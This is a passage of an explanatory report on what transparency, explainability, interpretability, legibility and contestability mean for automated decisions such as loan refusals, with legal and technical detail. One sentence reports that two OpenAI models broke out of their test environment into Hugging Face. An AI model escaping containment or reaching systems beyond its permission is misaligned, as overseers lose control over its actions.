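# Legibility, transparency, explainability, interpretability and contestability: what each means and what each can secure

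## Five terms and the argument that joins them

Transparency, explainability, interpretability, legibility and contestability are properties that regulators, engineers and political theorists ask of systems that make or shape decisions about people. Banks use such systems to choose borrowers, employers use them to screen job applications, and welfare agencies use them to select claims for fraud checks. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a developer fits a mathematical function, called the model, to records of past cases instead of writing the decision rule by hand. The model may contain millions of numbers that no person chose individually. As a result, the people affected by an output, and often the people who run the system, cannot tell why the system produced it.

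The five words name different answers to that problem. Explainability and interpretability belong mainly to explainable AI (XAI), the branch of computer science that builds methods for making models understandable. Transparency and contestability are used mainly in law and governance, and legibility has one meaning in robotics and another in political theory. But writers often use the words interchangeably, and much policy assumes that securing one of the properties leads to the next.

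### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank refuses her on the output of a learned model. The bank wants to know something it cannot observe, whether she will repay, so it works from things it can record, such as age, salary and existing debts. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, study this kind of refusal and write it as an inequality. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, let x be the values in her file, p(x) the model's estimate of the probability that someone with such a file repays, and t the threshold the bank has chosen for the risk it will bear. The bank lends if

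p(x) > t

and refuses otherwise. With t at 0.80, a file that scores 0.74 brings a refusal. The file can differ from the facts, because she made a slip on the form or because the bank stored bad data. The estimate can also differ from the true probability, since a developer had to learn it from a limited set of past borrowers. The applicant here is the *decision subject*, the person whom the automated decision is about.

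*Transparency* means that information about a system is available to some audience, whether or not that audience understands it. It is a property of the documents and records around the system. The bank might publish the list of fields in x, the code of the model, the threshold, or its error rates on test cases. Transparency depends on the audience, since a file that only a supervisor can see is transparent only to the supervisor. An audience with access can look up the information, copy it, test it, or pass it to someone better qualified. The applicant might learn that the bank counts missed phone bills, but she would not yet know whether hers caused the rejection.

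*Explainability* means that someone can give a particular person an account of a particular output, such as why the system refused her a loan. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the standard example, in which the bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan had her income been $5,000 higher. An algorithm typically finds such a statement by searching for the smallest change to her file that would flip the output. This is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account that a separate method or text supplies after the fact, without anyone reading the model. Such accounts are more or less *faithful* depending on how accurately they report what produced the output. The applicant can use the account to check the bank's figure for her income against her payslips. She can also treat it as *recourse*, advice on what to change to get a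 different decision next time.

A model has *interpretability* when a person can understand how it works by studying the model itself. If p were a ten-line table that added points for salary and subtracted them for missed payments, a loan officer could work out any applicant's score on paper, predict how a pay rise would change it, and notice a line that makes no sense. This takes some skill, so interpretability too depends on the reader. A model can be interpretable without anyone explaining anything to the applicant.

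*Legibility* means that an observer can tell what a system is doing or aiming at from what it shows. In robotics it refers to a behaviour's ability to reveal its objective, an idea whose formal version *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) credits to Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa in 2013. An online loan form that asks for three months of payslips, and then for a letter from the employer, shows that it is checking whether an applicant's income is steady, and she can respond to that aim before the bank decides. Political theorists use the word differently. For them, an administration makes a population or an institution legible by putting it into a form that an overseer can read. The applicant becomes legible to the bank when her finances are turned into a row of values x, and the bank becomes legible to its supervisor when it reports its refusals in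 a standard return. The overseer, who is usually the stronger party, can then count, compare and intervene.

*Contestability* is the property of a procedure that lets an affected person challenge an outcome before someone who has both the power and the duty to change it. A complaints desk that can only send apologies doesn't meet this standard because it lacks the power, and neither does a branch manager who may reopen a file but doesn't have to, because he lacks the duty. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, provides something like this. For certain automated decisions, it gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

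### Cases in which one property holds without the others

The same bank could treat the same applicant in any of the following ways.

| Case | What holds, and for whom | What is missing | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank publishes the full code of a model that nobody can follow | Transparency, for anyone who downloads it | Interpretability, and any reason for her own refusal | Hand the code to an expert, who cannot follow it either |
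| The bank scores applicants with a ten-line points table and keeps it secret | Interpretability, for the bank's own staff | Transparency to the applicant | Guess |
| The bank sends a fluent letter with a false reason | The form of an explanation, for the applicant | Faithfulness | Act on the reason, perhaps for nothing |
| The bank seals the decision, but an independent officer must rehear the application if she asks and can grant the loan | Contestability, for the applicant | Transparency, explainability and interpretability | Obtain a fresh decision |

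A system can also be legible without having the other four properties. For example, a form that keeps asking about steady income can make its aim plain even if applicants cannot see the code, get reasons for the decision or appeal it.

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit standing too weak. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Disclosing an algorithm is not enough. If the firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.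 A scoring rule could therefore be transparent to a judge but not to the customer.

In ordinary speech, the published code and the secret points table are both "black boxes". Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes models whose internals an observer cannot access from those whose internals are accessible but too complex to understand. Disclosure solves the first problem but not the second.

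The false letter is harder to classify, and some published definitions would count it as an explanation. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) calls a system explainable when its output comes with a further automatic output that has "the syntactic form of an explanation". The letter meets that test, but the paper also says that an explainable AI system should explain in a relevant and accurate manner, which the letter does not do. The paper's own example is the opposite case, a system that is interpretable but comes without an explanation. A simple linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, is interpretable to a reasonably skilled user, but a layperson who sees the weights will probably learn nothing from them until someone turns them into an explanation.

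### How published definitions conflict

None of the definitions above is standard, and Mittelstadt warns that no broadly agreed ones exist. The choice of definition changes the verdict on particular cases.

Of the five terms, transparency has the widest range of meanings. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, comes closest to this report's working definition. It defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. By that definition, the published code is transparent and the secret points table is not. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, calls a model transparent if it is understandable by itself. The secret table then qualifies, because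 anyone who saw it would understand it, but the published code does not. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes that transparency should require both access and understanding for people without a technical background, so neither case qualifies. Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" for questions about how a model works and "transparency" for questions about how people designed, tested and govern the system, so he would not decide either case by looking at the model. A teaching text from the Alan Turing Institute uses "transparency" for both the interpretability of the system and the justifiability of its design and outcomes.

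Part of the confusion comes from ordinary English. *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology* (Clinciu and Hastie, 2019) reports that dictionaries define "transparent" both as easily seen through and as easy to understand. A long computer program on a public website may be transparent only in the first sense, because anyone can see the code but it may still be hard to understand.

Sources also disagree about explainability and interpretability. According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the result means to the user. On this scheme, an applicant who asks why the bank refused her is asking for interpretability, whereas the working definitions would treat her question as a request for an explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define interpretability as a passive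 characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer (they add that the literature also expresses this as transparency). They define explainability as active, covering whatever a model does to clarify its workings for a given audience. A few lines later they define interpretability as an ability to explain, which is hard to reconcile with calling it passive. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, keep the contrast between passive and active but make explainability the more general idea. In their account, an agent interprets an object by assigning meaning to it, and a system explains itself by producing details or reasons to which the agent can assign meaning more easily.

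Others treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing. Clinciu and Hastie quote Tim Miller, an influential writer on explanation in AI, as saying "I equate interpretability with explainability". They disagree with him because they see reading a model and explaining its behaviour as different activities, and they use transparency as an umbrella term for both. Six years later, *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* still reports that writers use the two words interchangeably.

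Research on automated planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions towards a goal, links legibility and transparency, two terms that are far apart in governance. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) set out to sort a literature whose terms had "overlapping, and sometimes conflicting, semantics". Their table of concepts has a single entry for "Legibility or Transparency", and they treat the legibility of goals as equivalent to the transparency of plans. Both mean that an observer who watches the agent act can narrow down which goal it is pursuing. Transparency in this sense requires no document or other disclosure beyond the behaviour itself.

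Definitions of contestability also vary. Huang and Grote define it as providing enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) requires that the affected party be able to examine the reasoning behind the decision. The working definition requires only a forum with power and duty.

One reason to prefer thin definitions to rich ones is that they let evidence support or undermine the links between terms. If "transparent" meant understandable, the claim that transparent systems are understandable would be true by definition. Similarly, nobody would need to ask whether inspecting the reasoning helps an applicant contest a decision if "contestable" meant that she can inspect it. The working definitions therefore leave understanding out of both words, so that researchers can test whether disclosure is linked to understanding, and understanding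 to successful challenge.

### The joining argument

Policy documents usually demand these properties together, in sequence. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 14 experts in AI regulation and design, traces this sequence through the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). A group of appointed experts issued the guidelines after a consultation on a first draft drew more than 500 comments. The reasoning rests on two of the group's seven requirements, transparency and accountability. The transparency requirement covers records of data and processes, notice that one is dealing with a machine, and explainability. The accountability requirement covers auditing, the reporting of harms, and redress, which means an accessible way to remedy an unfair result.

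Schmude and colleagues connect the parts as follows. A trustworthy system has to be transparent. Its operators make it so by making its decisions explainable to decision subjects, the explanations give those people the information they need to contest, and they contest by using the means of redress. Applied to the loan, and with understanding and correction written out as steps of their own, the argument runs:

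1. Disclosed: the bank makes information about the model, its data and its use available.
2. Explained: from that information, someone produces an account for this applicant of why the system refused her.
3. Understood: she, or someone acting for her, grasps from the account what produced the refusal, well enough to see whether anything went wrong.
4. Contested: she takes the fault to a person who has the power and the duty to change the outcome.
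5. Corrected: that person changes what was wrong.

Interpretability and legibility are other ways of reaching understanding, rather than separate steps in the argument. An expert who can read the model directly does not need a separate explanation of it, and an observer who can infer a system's aim from its behavior may learn something without any disclosure.

The argument has wide support. The Court of Justice requires the Austrian firm to give an explanation that enables the customer to understand the decision and challenge it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, writing for engineers, say that understanding a system better can lead people to correct its deficiencies. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, includes credit among its examples and argues that without insight into such decisions, consumers cannot tell whether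 a decision is justified, detect errors or discrimination, or challenge unfair outcomes.

These statements make different claims. BEUC treats insight as *necessary* for challenge. NIST likewise writes that accountability presupposes transparency, and that transparency is often necessary for redress. A legislator who mandates disclosure and expects corrections to follow needs the stronger claim that each step is *sufficient* for the next, or at least makes it much more likely. Successful appeals against sealed decisions would be evidence against necessity, while published code that leads to no understanding is evidence against sufficiency. Much of the literature uses a word that could mean either. Freiesleben and colleagues list several ethical and legal scholars who treat explainable AI as an "enabler" of contestability, and complain that these scholars are often vague about how the enabling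 works.

Huang and Grote point out that when the question is whether a bank may use a model at all, developers and decision-makers have to show that it is reliable. When the question is the bank's refusal of one applicant, the applicant has to find the error. In the argument that joins the terms, she or whoever helps her therefore has to understand the account and contest the refusal, and the person who hears the challenge is responsible only for the correction.

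Finally, it treats transparency as a means. Gyevnar and colleagues find the same approach in European law, where transparency serves accountability and human rights. They contrast this with XAI, where researchers tend to treat transparency as an end in itself, a formal property of an algorithm, and they call the mismatch the "transparency gap". A bank could satisfy a computer scientist's test for a transparent model and still give applicants nowhere to take a complaint.

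### Reversal and repair

"Corrected" is ambiguous. A person might correct one decision (*reversal*) or whatever in the system produced the wrong decisions (*repair*).

Suppose the bank buys credit histories from a supplier that matches people by name and date of birth, and a stranger's default has ended up in the applicant's file. The fault is in x. An appeals officer can reverse the decision by striking out the default and granting the loan, but the supplier will go on matching records the same way, and the next applicant who shares a name and birth date with a defaulter will be refused too. Repair would require a better way of matching records, which would also help people who never complained. If the fault is instead in p, the model might underrate applicants with irregular income because nearly all the past borrowers in the data had salaries. An officer can look at this applicant's accounts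 and lend to her, but only someone with authority over the model can retrain it.

Repair can happen without reversal too. If the bank retrains its model in the spring, last autumn's refusals stand unless someone reopens them.

Recourse does neither of these things. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, which treats the decision as valid and shows the applicant how to change it by changing her circumstances, from contestation, which starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong. An applicant whose file wrongly includes a stranger's default may get a loan next year if she follows the advice to earn $5,000 more, but the default will still be in her file.

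Authors differ on what kind of correction a challenge should bring. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately limit contestability to reversal so that they can define the problem precisely. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026), on software that analyses political text, asks for clear authority to revise models, thresholds and label definitions, which is authority to repair. The experts whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed made a similar distinction based on who brings the challenge. An individual contests the decision about herself, usually against an officer of the institution. A group of decision subjects can challenge the institution over a pattern of decisions, for example through a class action, though the interviewees thought this route was underexplored in current EU law.

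## Transparency: the case for disclosure

The case for disclosure starts from the fact that an institution running an automated system knows far more about its own conduct than outsiders do. Outsiders can check very little until it discloses some of that knowledge. For example, applicants refused by a bank need records of many refusals to challenge a pattern of decisions, but each has only her own letter and the bank holds the rest.

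### What disclosure is for

The oldest argument for disclosure is that it deters misconduct. In *What Publicity Can Do* (1913), Louis Brandeis, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued that the law should make investment bankers tell investors what commissions they took. He wrote that sunlight "is said to be the best of disinfectants". The same applies to the loan model. A bank that must publish its refusal rates by district has a reason to check them first. Disclosure can have this effect even if few people read the figures, as long as the bank expects that one hostile reader might.

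Gyevnar and colleagues note that laws often try both to prevent harm and to allocate responsibility for the harm that happens anyway. Courts, auditors and journalists need information to help allocate that responsibility. The case of COMPAS, a program that several US states use in bail, sentencing and parole decisions, shows what such information can reveal. The program scores how likely a person is to reoffend, and its owner treats the calculation as a trade secret. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, recounts how journalists led by Julia Angwin compared the scores with what people went on to do. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled African Americans higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The journalists did not need the formula to find this, because they could get the scores and the later criminal records. Their finding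 began a long dispute about which measure of fairness is the right one, and critics could join in because they had the same data.

The COMPAS case also shows that disclosures can help people who never read them. A defendant could benefit from someone else's analysis without understanding the statistics. Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, cite a report for the European Parliament that distinguishes transparency for everyone from transparency for regulatory staff, outside forensic examiners or researchers, and they stress the need for a critical audience. They also warn that campaigns to make the public more "AI literate" can shift the work of scrutiny onto individual users. On this view, the loan applicant needs someone competent to read the disclosure on her behalf, such as a consumer group's statistician. Whether competent readers understand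 what they receive is a separate, empirical question.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, want companies to decide what to publish by asking who will use it and for which decisions. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations and is a client of Allison-Hope's.) Their example is a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic describing misuse of its models that it had disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic writes these reports for governments, security teams and rival developers, who can look for the same misuse elsewhere.

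Choosing who receives the information also helps with the main drawback of openness, which is that people can exploit what they learn. Walmsley gives the example of a job applicant who knows that a screening program favours certain universities and types "Oxford" into a CV in invisible white text. A bank has a similar reason to withhold some details from loan applicants, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a supervisor, who isn't seeking a loan.

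### Outward and functional transparency

Walmsley divides transparency by what the information is about. *Outward transparency* concerns a system's relation to its makers, its users and the media. *Functional transparency* concerns the system's inner workings.

Outward transparency includes being open about the values and motives behind a design, describing honestly what the system can and cannot do, and telling people when they are dealing with a machine. The bank would be open about its values if it said that it had tuned the model to avoid defaults even if this meant turning away good borrowers. In Walmsley's example, the airline Aer Lingus used a bot to handle customers' first messages on Twitter and did not tell them it was a bot unless they asked.

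Functional transparency can be about the system in general, which Walmsley calls "type", or about one output, which he calls "token". For the loan model, a type question is how it weighs missed payments against salary, and a token question is why it gave this applicant 0.74. Publishing code that nobody can follow answers neither question. Under the working definitions, type questions fall mostly under interpretability and token questions mostly under explainability.

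In Walmsley's view, makers can achieve outward transparency simply by being honest. Functional transparency is harder with machine learning, because the system forms its own rules from more data than a person can take in. Where it can't be achieved, he relies on a right to challenge decisions instead. But he also points out that general discrimination is easier to detect than a single discriminatory decision, because an analyst can compare how groups fare, while an institution can usually defend one decision with some plausible argument. This suggests that disclosed records are more useful for fixing a system than for overturning a single decision. The COMPAS analysis gave critics grounds to demand a different system, but it could not show that any particular defendant's score was wrong.

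### What the law requires

Five sets of rules cover most of what AI developers must now disclose in the European Union and California. Some require only that information reach a recipient, while others require that the recipient be able to understand something.

| Rule | Who informs whom | Information or understanding | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, EU AI Act | The maker of a high-risk system informs the organisation that uses it | Understanding, with a list of required information | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside regulated products |
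| Transparency chapter, EU code of practice | The maker of a general-purpose model informs firms that build on it, and regulators on request | Mostly information | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are enforceable since August 2026 |
| Training-content summary, Article 53 | The maker of a general-purpose model informs the public | Information | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| User notices, Article 50 | Makers and users of certain systems inform the people exposed to them | Information | Applies since August 2026 |
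| SB 53, California | Developers of the largest models inform the public and the state | Information | Took effect in January 2026 |

Article 13 applies to the loan because the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, such a system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, here the bank. The maker must also supply instructions that the bank's staff can understand. These must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, human oversight, known circumstances that could endanger health, safety or rights, and, when appropriate, its performance on particular groups.

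A software firm that delivers every item on that list still fails its duty if the loan officer cannot interpret a score of 0.74. But the firm owes this duty only to the bank. If the bank's staff understand the model perfectly and tell the applicant nothing, the firm has complied with Article 13.

Nobody has yet had to meet this requirement. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that would spell out how to comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments changed little of substance and mainly gave legislators more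 time.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models that other firms build into their products, are further along. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a standard form that shows who may receive each answer. The form has room for about 20 words on the model's architecture, 200 on why the developer made its main training choices, and a figure for the energy used in training. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can ask for the exact number of parameters (the learned numbers inside the model), while firms that build on the model get only a range. Those firms receive their part of the form without asking, but regulators have to request theirs, state a legal basis and keep the answers confidential. The code only encourages developers to consider releasing some of the material to the public.

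If a firm needs more information to gain "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, the code normally requires the developer to supply it within 14 days. The code does not set understanding as a standard for disclosure to the public.

Brandeis would have disliked this arrangement, because he thought it almost useless to file facts with an official and wanted them in large type in every circular that reached an investor. The modern defence of confidential filing is that an official can demand answers that an investor cannot. The AI Office has begun to do so, sending its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission can also evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or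 €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

The public does get the training-content summary, which must be "sufficiently detailed", and the notices. Chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI, and deepfakes must carry labels, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. A shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions must tell them so. Such a notice is the most limited form of outward transparency. It conveys one fact, and a person can act on it, for example by asking for a human, without knowing how the system works.

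California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest of them, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority with jurisdiction, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Developers may redact trade secrets, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 does not require that anyone be able to interpret a model's output, and because it concerns catastrophes, it does not help someone who has been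 refused a loan.

Incident reporting matters because outsiders otherwise depend on what a company chooses to announce. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

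### How much developers disclose

The best measure of what the public can find out is an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies against 100 indicators, each a piece of information such as the main sources of licensed training data or the energy that training consumed. The researchers asked companies to submit reports. For six that did not, including Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the researchers used AI agents to find the information and had people check every item. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more.

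The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects that use has. They often reported tests of capabilities and risks, but with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, an auditor cannot tell whether a model scored well because it had already seen the questions.

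The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the three figures are not strictly comparable. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, which prompted the companies to disclose new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several harder to meet. The newly scored companies also included the two lowest scorers. Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, one of the top three in 2025, had stopped publishing the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions it disclosed a year earlier.

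These results count against Walmsley's expectation that outward transparency is easy. Most of the missing information is about sources, resources and use, which a company could disclose without solving any problem in machine learning. The results also suggest that fear of embarrassment deters companies only up to a point. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers, unlike individual users, can insist on answers before they buy.

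### Disclosure that does not show conduct

A high score would not show whether a company behaves well, because some disclosures contain little information about behaviour. Jonathan Fox, a political scientist who studies accountability, distinguishes two kinds of transparency in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007). *Clear transparency* provides reliable information about how an institution performs, including who is responsible for what and where the money goes. *Opaque transparency* provides information that does not show how the institution makes decisions or what results from them, is released only nominally, or turns out to be unreliable.

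By this test, a bank that publishes its principles of fair lending has disclosed almost nothing. It would show what it does by publishing its refusal rates for comparable applicants, the errors it found in its files and the share of complaints it upheld. Under SB 53, a developer's framework, which states what it intends to do, is public, while an incident report, which describes something that happened, is exempt from public-records requests. Similarly, in the Index, companies that sign the EU code tend to disclose more about their usage policies, but usage itself remains among the most opaque subjects.

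Fox did not think clear transparency was enough either. It can make an institution answer for its conduct, but sanctions and compensation require someone with the power to impose them.

Opaque transparency can still be mistaken for real transparency, and Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, offer an explanation based on the word itself. English speakers routinely talk about knowing as seeing: they see a point, find an argument clear, or complain of being kept in the dark. Anyone who looks at a transparent material can see what is behind it, so calling an institution transparent implies that anyone who looks will know what happens inside. "Black box" implies the opposite. Larsson and Heintz argue that people in policy debates are therefore inclined to approve of transparency from the start, which may help explain why a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines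 found it to be the most common principle.

Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test whether the word leads legislators or the public to expect understanding. Article 13 fits their argument rather well, since it uses "transparent" for a condition in which the deployer can interpret the output. The metaphor suits the better arguments for disclosure much less well. Angwin's team collected records, matched them and calculated error rates rather than seeing through COMPAS, and without that work the public would have learned very little from the same records.

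In practice, an institution can offer disclosure to avoid a stricter rule. Larsson and Heintz cite Matthew Crain's 2018 study of US data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Crain concluded that transparency, presented as a way to empower consumers, could not overcome the structure of that business and at worst created "an illusion of reform".

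## Explainability: the case for giving reasons for each decision

Published records can show that a lender treats one group worse than another, but they rarely show whether it was wrong about a particular person. The woman the bank refused wants to know why it refused her. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has given the best-known argument that the bank owes her an explanation. Three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute have argued that the bank can give her one without anyone having to understand the model.

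### Informed self-advocacy

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) takes an early example from schools. In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that rated teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher there, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

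To turn that complaint into a right, Vredenburgh uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, in which a right is a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.

The interest she has in mind is *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to navigate their rules. A loan applicant exercises it when she argues that lenders should not count postcodes, when she pays off a debt before applying, and when she shows that a default on her file is someone else's. These abilities depend on each other. Spending two years clearing a debt does little good if the bank may refuse you over somebody else's default and you would never find out.

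Vredenburgh limits the claim to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, and she includes private firms that distribute goods people need for a fair start, such as credit.

People may be unable to use evidence of wrongdoing without an explanation, even if the evidence alone would be easier to provide. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a string of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications included a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and his father used this to file a discrimination complaint, although Behm never received an explanation. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that most people in his position would have known what to do. A jobseeker who learns that an employer turned her down over her credit score also has evidence, but she is unlikely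 to see what is wrong with the decision unless someone tells her that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, which it may well not be.

On this view, a person affected by a decision needs to know the rule and the reason for it. Most explanation software doesn't quite provide this. Vredenburgh asks institutions to describe their rules in fairly general terms and to say why they think them appropriate. She wants people planning ahead to have information about what generally causes people to repay or default, which she distinguishes from statements about how one model's inputs affect its output. She points to an Australian system that spread welfare claimants' yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights and so raised false debts against people with seasonal work. Once public campaigns had explained the method, people could correct their notices without knowing how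 the system had handled their own file.

General rules will not always be enough. Vredenburgh accepts that lenders owe more personal explanations in societies where people depend heavily on credit, and she notes that US law already requires creditors to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. She also wants people to have free expert help in using the explanations they receive, much like the help caseworkers give in welfare offices. After Indiana tried automating welfare eligibility, a state senator complained that people who received a "failure to cooperate" notice no longer had anyone to call about the missing signature or document. Vredenburgh concedes that an explanation cannot overturn a refusal of benefits where there is no appeals process.

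### Reasons without opening the model

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue that an explanation can help the recipient understand why she got a decision, give her grounds to contest it, or show her what to change next time, all without describing the model's internal logic. In their example, a bank writes to an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if she earned £45,000.

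She can check the first figure against her payslips or treat the second as a target. The GDPR already lets her correct false records, but as Wachter and colleagues read it, nobody has to tell her which records affected the decision, and a large lender may hold tens of thousands of items about her. From the counterfactual, she knows which ones to check first. The bank can also provide it without revealing other customers' data or much about the model. Wachter and colleagues propose that institutions provide counterfactuals on request after any automated decision, including favourable ones and those in which a person also took part.

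The letter doesn't tell her why income should count for so much, and Vredenburgh would say she needs to know that to object to the rule. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals may be insufficient where people need to understand how a system works, and that counterfactuals do not supply the statistics needed to test for bias. Their proposal is best understood as a minimum that a bank could start providing at once and at little cost.

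### Four ways to produce an explanation

Counterfactuals are one of four widely used post-hoc methods. In all four, a program feeds altered files into the model and records the scores without examining its internals, so the bank can use any of them on any model. Suppose the applicant earns $40,000, owes $12,000 and scores 0.74 against a threshold of 0.80. The figures below are invented to illustrate the kind of result each method yields.

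| Method | Question it answers | What the bank could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would have brought approval? | With an income of $45,000 you would have got the loan |
| LIME | How does the score move as files close to hers change? | Each extra $1,000 of income adds about 1.4 points, and each extra $1,000 of debt removes about 1.7 |
| Shapley values | How much did each field contribute to the gap between her score and the average? | Your income cost you 6.5 points and your debts 4.5 |
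| Anchors | Which facts were enough to fix the refusal, whatever else was in the file? | We refuse nearly all files like yours with income below $42,000 and debts above $10,000 |

*Counterfactuals.* To train a model, a developer holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights. Wachter and colleagues turn this round. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the file, looking for the altered file x′ that minimises

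λ (p(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is a target score just above 0.80. The first term penalises x′ for missing the target, the second penalises it for being far from the real file, and λ sets the balance between them. The program raises λ until the score comes close enough to the target. For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the fields and MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much field k typically varies between applicants. This distance tends to change only a few fields, which keeps the resulting sentence short.

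The choice of distance measure can determine which explanation she gets. Suppose that either $5,000 more income or $4,000 less debt would have brought approval. In dollars, the debt change is smaller. But if incomes typically vary by $10,000 and debts by $5,000, the formula scores the income change at 0.5 and the debt change at 0.8, so the program reports the income change, although either explanation would be true. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, partly because the nearest one may involve something they cannot change.

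They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With an ordinary squared distance, the program produced fractional values for race, and when they restricted race to the two recorded values, it produced impossible grade averages, one of them −1.6. The weighted distance fixed this. With it, the smallest change that would give the Black students in their examples an average predicted grade involved a different exam score and being white. A one-sentence counterfactual was therefore enough to show that the model depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

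*LIME*, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The program makes many altered copies of the file and obtains the model's score for each. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original, then fits a simple linear formula g to the weighted scores. In slightly simplified notation, it picks the g that minimises

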